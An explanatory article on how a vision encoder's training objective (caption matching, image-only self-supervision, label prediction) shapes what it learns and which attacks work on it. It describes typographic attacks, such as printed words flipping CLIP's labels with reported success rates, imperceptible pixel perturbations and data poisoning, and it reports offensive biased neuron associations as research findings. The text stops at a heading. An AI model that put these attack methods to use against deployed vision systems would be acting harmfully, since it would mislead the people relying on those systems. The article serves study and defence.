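# How the training objective shapes what a vision model learns and which attacks work on it

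## How vision encoders are trained and how they are attacked

Computer vision models sort, describe and search pictures, and some make mistakes that no person would. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, labels a photograph of a Granny Smith apple as an apple, but labels it an iPod if someone sticks a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on the fruit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In a typographic attack like this one, a written word in the image leads the model to report the word instead of the object. OpenAI said the attack takes "no more technology than pen and paper".

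OpenAI blamed CLIP's joint training on text and images for its vulnerability to typographic attacks, and five years later that is still a common explanation. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that matching images with captions teaches the model both to recognise objects and to read text, and that the two abilities become entangled. If so, the choice of training objective (the quantity that training minimises or maximises) partly determines which attacks will work. But the training images or the size of the network might matter just as much. The answer matters well beyond CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes encoders of this type as the foundation of many modern vision-language models, which receive images and answer in text, and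 *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the same attack on household robots.

### From pixels to an embedding

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other components to use. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the arrow's direction carries the information. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A good encoder gives photographs of two different tigers a high similarity even if almost none of their pixels match.

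Most encoders in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from language processing. The network first cuts the image into square patches. With 16-pixel squares, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix converts each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image.

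The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 32 in "Huge". Each layer begins with attention, in which every vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. An attention head is one learned way of setting those weights. Base runs 12 heads in parallel in each layer, so different heads can capture different relations between patches. A small network then processes each vector separately, which completes the layer. Images are divided into patches because attention over individual pixels would require far more computation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) points out that the computation grows with the square of the number of elements. Attention takes about 38,000 comparisons for 196 patches, against 2.5 billion for the 50,176 pixels of the same image.

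An extra vector, the class token, passes through the layers with the patches. It starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no part of the picture, and its role is to collect a summary. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* gives the example of a cat photograph, in which the class token attends to the patches that contain the head, tail and whiskers. The token's final state usually serves as the embedding of the whole image. A printed word can then affect the embedding only through the class token. *Not What You Asked For* summarises work that traces this transfer of information in CLIP to specialised attention heads in the later layers.

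### Three families of objective

Before training, an encoder's weights are random. The objective determines which changes to those weights count as progress, and three families of objective dominate.

CLIP is the standard example of caption matching. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. They trained an image network and a text network together. At each step the networks process 32,768 images and their captions, and training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the 32,767 others. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but dropped this because the model learned to recognise objects much more slowly.

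Image-only self-supervision trains a vision model without text. DINOv2, built at Meta by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), uses two versions of a network, a "student" and a "teacher". They process different crops of the same image, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so the training targets come from the network itself. The objective also hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those places. An automatic pipeline selected the 142 million training images from 1.2 billion web images for their visual resemblance to curated collections. Part of the motivation for DINOv2 was that captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model trained on them may miss what they leave out.

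In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger successor with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), then distilled it by training smaller networks to reproduce its outputs. DINOv3's main training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). The masked autoencoder (MAE) belongs to the same image-only family but has a more literal task: reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches.

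Label prediction is the oldest of the three. The model learns to assign each image to one of a fixed set of categories that people chose. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained versions of the original vision transformer this way on ImageNet (1.3 million images in 1,000 categories), ImageNet-21k (14 million images) and JFT, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 categories.

### Getting an answer out of an embedding

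CLIP uses embeddings to label images by zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes a caption for each candidate category, such as "a photo of an apple". The text encoder embeds the captions, the image encoder embeds the picture, and CLIP selects the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 (a supervised classifier of an older, convolutional design) without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Because CLIP can only select from the captions it is given, a list with "apple" and "iPod" but no caption for an apple with a note on it excludes the most accurate description of the attacked picture.

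A self-supervised model has no text encoder, so it can't do zero-shot classification until someone adds one. The dino.txt method keeps the vision encoder fixed and trains a text encoder, along with some lightweight connecting layers, to match it. *dinov3.seg* (2026) describes versions for DINOv2 and DINOv3.

The more common way to examine such a model is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled images, and fit a simple classifier that scores each category with a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Radford and colleagues note that CLIP's zero-shot classifier has the same mathematical form, except that its weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled examples. On most of their datasets, it scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a probe on the same embeddings, so the embeddings held information that the zero-shot classifier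 did not use. A probe measures what someone could extract from an embedding, which may be much more than a given system uses. This matters for typographic attacks because a probe might recover a printed word from an encoder even if the word never changes how the encoder's images are labelled.

### What the attacker changes

Attacks on vision models differ in what the attacker has to alter, and so in what access the attacker needs.

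The attacker may change the visible content of the scene, as typographic attacks do by adding words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) printed "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They compare the method with two earlier ones: adversarial patches, which are printed stickers that make a classifier label an image as, say, a toaster, and specially made objects, such as a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier misclassifies as a rifle. Both take computation to design, while a typographic attack requires only a guess about what the model responds to.

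Alternatively, the attacker can leave the scene alone and change the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The usual method calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the probability of the wrong label, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats until the label flips. This calculation needs the model's weights or a good stand-in for them. *Pixels still beat text* tried both handwritten labels and pixel changes on CLIP and reports that the pixel changes flipped labels very easily on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Pixel changes may therefore be a more serious weakness for CLIP than the better-known handwritten labels.

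In data poisoning, the attacker puts manipulated examples in the training set so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker must be able to influence the training data but needs no access to the model once training has begun.

The link between training objective and vulnerability is easiest to argue for attacks that use written words, because training on captions encourages CLIP to associate lettering in images with objects. There is no equally simple argument for attacks that change pixels or poison the training data, and a result about one kind of attack should not be assumed to apply to the others.

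### Three levels of reading

In the common claim that CLIP can read and self-supervised models cannot, "read" covers three properties, and a model may have one without the next.

Text is legible in an embedding when a probe or a similar test can recover the letters or words. Its meaning is represented when words with related meanings, such as "germany" and "berlin", have nearby embeddings. A third property, word–object alignment, holds when the embedding of a printed word, such as "tiger", points in the same direction as the embedding of a photograph of that object.

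Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for these properties in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They printed each word on 96 background photographs, subtracted the embedding of the same photograph with the lettering scrambled into a texture, and averaged the differences. They then subtracted the average over all the words, which left a direction specific to each word, and looked at which other words and photographed objects had similar directions.

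Models that did well at one level did not always do well at another. DINOv3-L, one of the smaller distilled models, placed a word's plural or base form among its ten nearest neighbours 73% of the time, but a country's capital only 12% of the time, so it captures the form of words well but their meaning poorly. The larger DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B both placed the capital among the ten nearest for 60% of countries, slightly above the 55% for a Base-sized CLIP. These two models differed in how well they matched printed names to photographs. When each printed name was compared with 1,000 photographed categories, the right category was among the ten closest for about 65% of names with DINOv3-H, about 33% with DINOv3-7B, and about 86% with CLIP. Gjølbye and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap between the two DINOv3 models.

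Testing whether a vision model can read requires care. An untrained transformer retrieved a word's one-letter variant a third of the time, merely because words like "torch" and "touch" share most of their pixels. A supervised classifier may mistake letters for objects. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tested ResNeXt, an image-only classifier, on images of lettering, and its low-confidence guesses included "sunglass" and "loupe", presumably because of the round shapes in the lettering. In the same study, CLIP classified an apple labeled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence.

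A typographic attack on zero-shot classification depends on word–object alignment, and a little algebra shows why. Let *f* be the embedding of the plain apple photograph and *d* the change that the note makes to it. Let *a* and *p* be the embeddings of the captions "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", both scaled to length 1. The iPod caption wins when

*d* · (*p* − *a*) > *f* · (*a* − *p*).

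The right-hand side is the apple caption's lead before the note is added. The left-hand side measures how far the note moves the embedding towards the iPod caption and away from the apple caption. If the encoder can only tell printed words apart, the notes "iPod" and "pizza" produce different values of *d*, but there is no reason for either to point towards the matching caption. If the encoder also represents what the words mean, the printed word "iPod" may lie close to other printed brand names but still far from pictures of the device. The vector *d* reliably favours *p* only when the printed word and the object share a direction, because caption training has already placed *p* close to photographs of iPods.

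This argument applies mainly to zero-shot classification. In a vision-language model, a language model processes the encoder's output and could in principle recover legible text from it and interpret that text. An encoder without word–object alignment might therefore resist the iPod note when used as a classifier but still transmit the word "iPod" to the language model in a larger system.

### Why famous models make poor comparisons

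The well-known CLIP-style and self-supervised models differ in nearly everything, including their training objective. This makes it hard to isolate the objective's effect by showing the apple and its note to one model of each kind and seeing which is fooled.

| Model | Objective | Main training data | Parameters, largest vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | caption matching | 400 million image–caption pairs | about 307 million |
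| DINOv2 | image-only self-supervision | 142 million images | 1.1 billion |
| DINOv3 | image-only self-supervision | 1.689 billion images | 7 billion |
| Original vision transformer | label prediction | up to 303 million labelled images | 632 million |

No two rows differ in the objective alone. Architecture also varies, since several CLIP models, including the one in which Goh and colleagues measured their attacks, use a convolutional network instead of a transformer. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the amount of training differed between CLIP and the original DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2. Counting repeats, CLIP trained on 12.8 billion images and DINO on 384 million, and their computing time differed by a factor of about 70.

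Models trained with the same objective can also behave differently. *CLIPPO* (2022) tested several caption-trained models on photographs of objects with misleading notes attached, and the notes had little effect on any of them. One of these models receives its captions as images of printed text, which suggests that learning to match lettering with pictures is not enough to create the weakness. Among image-only models, DINOv3-H has strong word–object alignment, while Gjølbye and colleagues detected none in the largest DINOv2 model. Size does not explain the difference, because that DINOv2 model and Web-DINO-1B, another image-only model, each have at least a billion parameters and show no alignment.

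The cleaner approach is to train both kinds of model from scratch with the same architecture on the same images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues later did this, but with only 10 million images, a fourteenth of DINOv2's training set and a fortieth of CLIP's.

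## What each training loss rewards and what it discards

Finished models differ in many ways at once, so it helps to work out from the formulas alone what each objective should teach. Training computes a number called the loss for each batch of images and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. It does not directly encourage abilities that leave the loss unchanged.

Four book covers can have the same colours, layout and stock photograph and differ only in their printed titles. The training objective determines how much an encoder is penalised for ignoring those titles.

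### Labels and captions

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for every category: *s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ, where *h* is the embedding and *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ are learned weights. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label *l*:

*L* = −log [ exp(*s*ₗ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ) ].

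All four covers have the label "book jacket". Once the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02 for each cover. Detecting lettering may help lower the loss, since lettering is evidence for a book jacket, but telling the titles apart cannot, because the correct label is the same for all four.

CLIP uses the same formula with the captions in the batch as the categories. Let *x*ᵢ be the embedding of image *i* and *y*ⱼ that of caption *j*, both scaled to length 1, and let *t* be a learned multiplier. The loss for image *i* is

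*L*ᵢ = −log [ exp(*t* *x*ᵢ · *y*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ) ].

This is the InfoNCE loss. Radford and colleagues make it symmetric by averaging it with the loss for the reverse task, picking the right image for each caption.

If each cover is now captioned with its title and the four pairs form a batch, an encoder that detects only "book" produces the same embedding four times. Its loss is lowest when each caption gets a probability of 1/4, which gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If a second encoder distinguishes the titles and scores the right caption 5 logits above each of the others, that caption gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 0.98, and the loss falls to 0.02. A small difference in cosine similarity can produce this margin because CLIP multiplies the similarity by a factor that started at about 14 and was capped at 100. At the cap, a difference of 0.05 is enough.

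CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pairs, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4. If these four covers are the only books in the batch, recognising that each shows a book cuts their loss from 10.4 to 1.39, and reading the covers removes the rest. Most of the reduction in loss therefore comes from recognition. Reading helps when a batch contains images that recognition alone cannot separate.

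Training on captions also pushes the encoder somewhat towards word–object alignment. If a book cover has the title "Tiger", training moves the cover's embedding towards that of a caption containing the word "tiger", and it moves photographs of tigers towards captions containing the same word. But the loss does not require the cover and the photographs to have similar embeddings. The text encoder could place "Tiger, a novel" far from "a tiger in long grass", and the matching images would then be far apart too.

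SigLIP, a later caption-matching model, replaces the choice among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pairing. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, use the loss

*L*ᵢⱼ = log [ 1 + exp(−*z*ᵢⱼ (*t* *x*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ + *b*)) ],

where *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise. They start *t* at 10 and *b* at −10, because almost all pairings in a batch are wrong and the model should begin by expecting a mismatch. On the four covers, an encoder blind to titles can do no better than a match probability of 1/4 for every pairing, which costs 2.25 per cover. Logits of +5 for true pairs and −5 for the others cost 0.03. The reward for reading therefore survives the change of formula.

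### Two views of one cover

DINO has no captions to match. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), the teacher and the student each turn a view of an image into probabilities over a set of outputs with no assigned meaning. If *q* is the teacher's distribution for one view and *p* the student's for another, the loss is

*L* = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ.

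The teacher receives two large crops, typically covering more than half the image. The student receives those and several small ones. Random colour changes, blurring and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels) make the views differ further.

The outputs for two crops of one cover can match without the model reading any text, because the crops share a background colour, a layout and parts of the photograph. The colour changes make colour a less reliable cue but leave the other cues intact. The loss even discourages using the title to some extent, because a small crop from the bottom corner does not contain it. From that crop, the student cannot reproduce an output that depends on the title, so the loss is lower if the output ignores it.

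The DINO loss also doesn't compare one cover with another, so all four could share an output without raising the loss. Two adjustments to the teacher prevent the model from giving every image in the training set the same output. Subtracting a running average keeps one dimension from dominating, and a low softmax temperature keeps the probabilities from spreading out evenly. The four covers can still share an output as long as other images get different ones.

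DINOv2 is a little different. Oquab and colleagues add a patch-level version of the same loss and a term that spreads embeddings out,

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from embedding *i* to its nearest neighbour in the batch. This term grows without limit as two embeddings approach each other. If several look-alike covers land in one batch, their lettering is one of the few things that can keep them apart. That rewards legible text, but it gives the word "tiger" no reason to lie near a tiger.

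### Filling in hidden patches

The masked autoencoder's loss is an average squared error in pixel values. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide 75% of the patches, which leaves 49 of 196 visible, and compute

*L* = (1/*m*) Σ (*û* − *u*)²

over the *m* pixel values in the hidden patches, where *u* is the true value and *û* the predicted one. Completing a half-hidden letter takes some knowledge of letter shapes, and knowing common words could help with a letter that is hidden entirely. The reward is proportional to area, though, and a title covers few pixels. When the whole title is hidden, the best guess under squared error is an average of the plausible letters, which is a blur.

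What a model learns from this loss also depends on choices outside the formula. A missing patch is often easy to fill in from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene, which is why He and colleagues hide so many. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 73.5% accuracy at their preferred setting, but hiding too few patches lowered it to as little as 54.6%. The depth of the decoder, which turns embeddings back into pixels, also matters. With a one-layer decoder instead of an eight-layer one, the probe reached only 65.5%. He and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's last layers, which specialise in reconstruction unless the decoder is deep enough to handle it.

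### What a perfect solution would keep

The book covers are one contrived case. Several theorems describe what an encoder keeps if training succeeds completely, and each needs strong assumptions.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed the InfoNCE loss for an encoder *f* that places images on a sphere of radius 1. As the number of non-matching examples grows, the loss (minus a constant that depends only on that number) approaches

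−*t* E[*f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁺)] + E[ log E[exp(*t* *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*⁻))] ],

where E is an average, *x*⁺ is the partner of *x*, and *x*⁻ is a random other example. The expression before the plus sign is lowest under perfect alignment, when partners have identical embeddings. The rest is lowest under perfect uniformity, when embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder thus gains by dropping whatever differs between partners and using what they share to tell examples apart.

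The proof assumes one encoder, unlimited non-matching examples, and pairs in which either member could equally well have come first. CLIP uses two encoders and pairs photographs with sentences, so the result applies to it only by analogy. With a finite set of images and altered copies of them, no encoder can achieve both perfect uniformity and perfect alignment, because perfect alignment would put every copy of an image at the same point.

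*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) covers training on images and captions. Their model divides the causes of an image and its caption into content, which both always share; style, which may change between them; and factors that affect only the image or only the caption. They prove that encoders which minimise a limiting form of the symmetric loss recover the content and nothing else, up to an invertible transformation. On the book covers, the title is content, and the typeface, which no caption mentions, is a factor that affects only the image.

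The theorem requires that:

- smooth, invertible processes generate both the image and the caption;
- every factor varies continuously;
- the content matches exactly in every pair, while each element of style has some chance of changing;
- the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are content factors.

Printed words don't meet the continuity condition, because there is no smooth path from "iPod" to "pizza". Many web captions leave out the writing in the picture, so the exact matching condition fails too.

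Daunhawer and colleagues also tested how well the result holds outside these conditions. They rendered scenes of a single object with captions that named its shape and position. The image encoder kept both. Regardless of embedding size, it mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour, which the captions never mentioned. It kept the object's colour, which the captions described inexactly, when the embedding was large enough. The text encoder kept some information about the captions' phrasing, which was unrelated to the image, and the researchers attributed this to phrasing being discrete. The main pattern therefore seems to hold outside the theorem's conditions, but an encoder can keep more than the theorem predicts when the factors are discrete.

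### Features that compete

A low loss does not determine which shared features an encoder uses. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that, for any given feature, both an encoder that distinguishes it and one that ignores it can reach the minimum of the InfoNCE loss. If colour alone varies enough to spread the images evenly over the sphere, an encoder that uses only colour is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, and the same may be true of an encoder that uses only shape. The proof assumes unlimited non-matching examples and independent features that are each spread evenly over a sphere. Real images don't fit these assumptions neatly, but the result still shows that the loss can leave the choice of features open.

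*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) showed that a contrastive loss can strongly favor one object in an image over another. The paper used SimCLR, an image-only method that matches two altered views of an image and separates them from other images. Chen, Luo and Li put two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 pixels across and enlarged the other from 20 to 80. A linear probe's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. With a lower temperature, it fell only to 39.9%. With a supervised network, it stayed at 99%.

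A title under a large photograph is in much the same position as the small digit. But a network can also learn writing at the expense of objects, as it did when Chen and colleagues overlaid nine copies of one digit on each ImageNet photograph. Adding more distinct digits to the training set raised digit accuracy and sharply lowered object accuracy. So even with an image-only objective, a written symbol that appears in both views and is easy to recognise can displace the object in what the network learns.

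They acknowledge that these images are artificial, and they worked mostly with methods that use explicit non-matching examples. In preliminary tests, BYOL, which uses no such examples and helped inspire DINO, also learned an easy artificial signal at the expense of the picture. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, had this problem much less. This is weak evidence that reconstruction losses discard less information.

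The features a model learns depend partly on what the altered views have in common. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained on data made of a few meaningful signals plus heavy noise. It proves that the network learns the noise when the inputs are unaltered, but that masking random parts of the input leads it to learn the signals. In the paper's experiments on real photographs, cropping alone left mixtures of colours in the learned features, and distorting the colours removed some of them and improved the edges and shapes. CLIP's training altered images only by taking a random square crop, so it did not discourage the model from learning colour in this way.

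The features a contrastive loss rewards also depend on the other examples in the batch. Robinson and colleagues proved that if all the examples being compared share a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss ignores that feature. In a batch made up only of the look-alike covers, colour and layout don't distinguish one cover from another, so even an image-only contrastive loss would reward the encoder for using the lettering.

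### Collapse in classifiers

Neural collapse is the usual reason to expect label prediction to discard information. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training 480 classifiers long after they made almost no errors on their training images. The embeddings of images with the same label converged on a single point, their class mean. The class means became equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(*C* − 1) between any two of *C* classes. The classifier's weights lined up with those means, and it assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean.

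The collapse finding covers only the last layer before the classifier, on training images, with equal numbers of images per class and no random alterations. If collapse were complete, all book jackets would share one embedding and no probe could recover a title from it. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the best possible solutions for these architectures are approximately collapsed, and more closely so as depth grows, but training may stop short of the best solution. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a network whose embeddings of training images had collapsed did not show the same collapse on test images.

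### Why "not required" does not mean "not learned"

A model can have an ability that its loss does not require. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs had one label and cats and ships another. The loss therefore did not reward telling an aeroplane from a dog. The embeddings collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. An automatic clustering method found these without using the original labels, and a linear classifier trained on the result identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as the same architecture does when trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

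One reason is that a model can keep structure it learned earlier in training. Yang and colleagues saw the ten natural groups form early and the five labelled ones become dominant later, without erasing them. Another is that several solutions can have the same loss, as Robinson and colleagues proved. It also matters where researchers take the embedding from. DINO's loss applies after a small extra network called the projection head, but the embeddings people generally use come from before it, so the head can remove a title that the embedding still contains.

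Finally, a model can learn a feature that the loss doesn't reward directly if the feature helps with something the loss does reward. If one crop of an image shows only a bakery's sign and another shows the bread, reading the sign helps to predict the second crop. This may be part of why DINOv3 represents word meaning without captions, although no one could have predicted that from the formula alone.

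The counterexample is limited because aeroplanes and dogs look so different that a network probably needs separate features to give them the same label. It needs no such features for two covers that differ only in their titles. The merged classes therefore show only that the loss formula doesn't rule out titles surviving in a classifier, not that they do survive.

Conversely, a model may not learn to read even when its loss rewards reading. SimCLR could have used the small digit to tell images apart, but it barely learned the digit.

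### Predictions

The formulas and theorems are best treated as a source of expectations, which evidence from trained models can then support or overturn:

- With the same images and architecture, caption matching should produce stronger word–object alignment than image-only training. If the difference disappears, the objective was not the cause.
- Alignment in caption-trained models should depend on the captions. It should weaken if the captions stop repeating the words printed in the images, even though the loss formula stays the same.
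- Image-only models may well hold legible text. If they also align words with objects, the link has to come from pictures in which the two appear together, so it should vary with the training images.
- A classifier's last layer should hold less about the wording of a sign than its earlier layers, and a printed class name should rarely change its answer unless lettering itself is a cue for some class.
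- Details that captions seldom mention, such as an object's exact orientation, should be easier to recover from image-only models than from CLIP-style ones.
- For attacks on pixel values, the one relevant claim concerns classifiers: Papyan and colleagues report that theirs became harder to fool as collapse progressed. That compares a classifier with its earlier self, so it gives no ranking of the three objectives.

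## Inspecting single neurons: CLIP units that respond to a thing and to its name

The formulas don't determine which features a trained network learns, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in a photograph, in a drawing and as a printed word. They named these units multimodal neurons and used them to explain typographic attacks. If one unit responds to both a thing and its name, adding the written name to an image can give the model false evidence that the thing is there.

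Most of Goh and colleagues' examples come from RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, a convolutional network. A neuron in such a network is a learned filter that produces one number, its activation, at each position in the image. Goh and colleagues concentrated on the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons. A single attention step then pools their activations into the embedding that CLIP outputs.

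### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Goh and colleagues also used feature visualisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the neuron's activation. This tends to produce a jumble when a neuron responds to several kinds of image, so they added a term to the objective that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces or printed text. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

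All of these methods favour extreme activations, and a neuron may behave differently at ordinary ones. For a few neurons, the researchers therefore collected images across the whole range of activations and sorted them by hand without seeing the activation values. One of these neurons responds to Donald Trump. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him, while associates such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses.

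Goh and colleagues studied how neurons combine to predict a label by fitting a sparse linear probe, which can use only a few neurons for each ImageNet category. With an average of three neurons per category, the probe's top five guesses included the right label 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A few neurons can therefore carry a lot of information about an object.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

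Neuron 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a human neuron reported in 2005 by a team led by the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga. That neuron, recorded through electrodes implanted in the brain, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name.

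The researchers compared both with a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier trained on labeled images. That neuron responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

The comparison with the brain is based on which inputs activate a unit, so it provides little evidence about how either system computes its response. A CLIP neuron also doesn't usually represent just one person. A neuron for Barack Obama responds more weakly to Michelle Obama as well, and most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of these neurons as topics, like the themes that language models learn from words that occur together.

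The topics cover a wide range. In a random sample of 50 neurons, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that were each recognisable, and 6% made no sense to them. They sorted the neurons into families, including:

- **People.** Every CLIP model they examined had a Trump neuron. Others respond to Jesus Christ or to Hitler, along with related symbols.
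- **Regions.** About 4% of neurons respond to a part of the world through its place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife. Many also respond to the right area of an unlabelled world map.
- **Emotions.** Dozens of neurons respond to expressions, body language and words. They combine to cover feelings that have no neuron, so "bored" is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy".
- **Art styles.** These respond to the way someone drew, rendered or photographed an image.
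- **Counting.** These detect repeated copies of a person or thing and distinguish how many there are.

A few neurons, such as one for words ending in "-ing", respond more to spelling than to meaning. Spelling and meaning also mix in the layer as a whole. The printed words whose activations most resembled those of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Les".

CLIP recognised many non-Latin scripts, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it linked a word in one of these scripts to its meaning. OpenAI had filtered the training data to English. What CLIP can read therefore seems to depend on its data as well as its objective.

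### From piggy banks to "$$$"

OpenAI illustrated the typographic attack with neuron 1330, which it calls the finance neuron. Photographs of piggy banks activate this neuron, so a linear probe trained on labelled photographs can learn to use its activation as evidence for "piggy bank". The printed string "$$$" also activates the neuron.

If someone prints "$$$" across a photograph of a dog, the neuron's activation rises by Δ, and the score for "piggy bank" rises by *w*Δ, where *w* is the neuron's weight in the probe. As with the iPod note, the label changes if the text's total effect is larger than the original label's lead.

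Goh and colleagues tested how often printed text flips the classifier's label. They printed each text at the same eight positions, in the same font, on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. An attack succeeded if the target category became the most likely label, and images that already had that label did not count. Before any attack, the classifier labelled 74.2% of images correctly. The tests varied the text and not the neuron, so they do not measure how much of the change passes through neuron 1330.

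| Printed text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by inspecting neurons, and "shark" by searching ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked. Their most successful attacks had a success rate of 97%. These rates are for eight printed copies of a text and should not be applied to a single handwritten note. The researchers also put handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification, but they gave no success rate for these labels.

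The rates come from linear probes, which do not use CLIP's text encoder, so the word "trash" must move the image's embedding towards photographs of bins, not just towards a caption about them. This is good evidence that the image encoder itself aligns words with objects. Text that is only associated with the target, such as "meow" or "$$$", can also work.

### Harmful associations and a missing city

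The same tendency to associate concepts produced neurons that OpenAI found troubling. Neuron 1895 responds to the Middle East and to terrorism, and neuron 395 links immigration with Latin America. Neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, an association that had already caused a scandal in photo-tagging software. Goh and colleagues also compared the model's activations for images of different words. The closest match to "Terrorist", apart from words containing "terror", was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

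Some of these associations affect how CLIP combines neurons. The combination for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and the one for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people. Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not by itself make a model prejudiced. A neuron that responds to hate speech, for example, could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. But OpenAI expected the biases to survive further training and be hard to anticipate.

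A list of neurons also omits some concepts that a model represents. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often identify San Francisco as the location of their personal photographs, and sometimes the neighbourhood too. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and the city did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They concluded that the model probably represents San Francisco as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. Failing to find a neuron for a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not learned it.

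### What a neuron adds to the output

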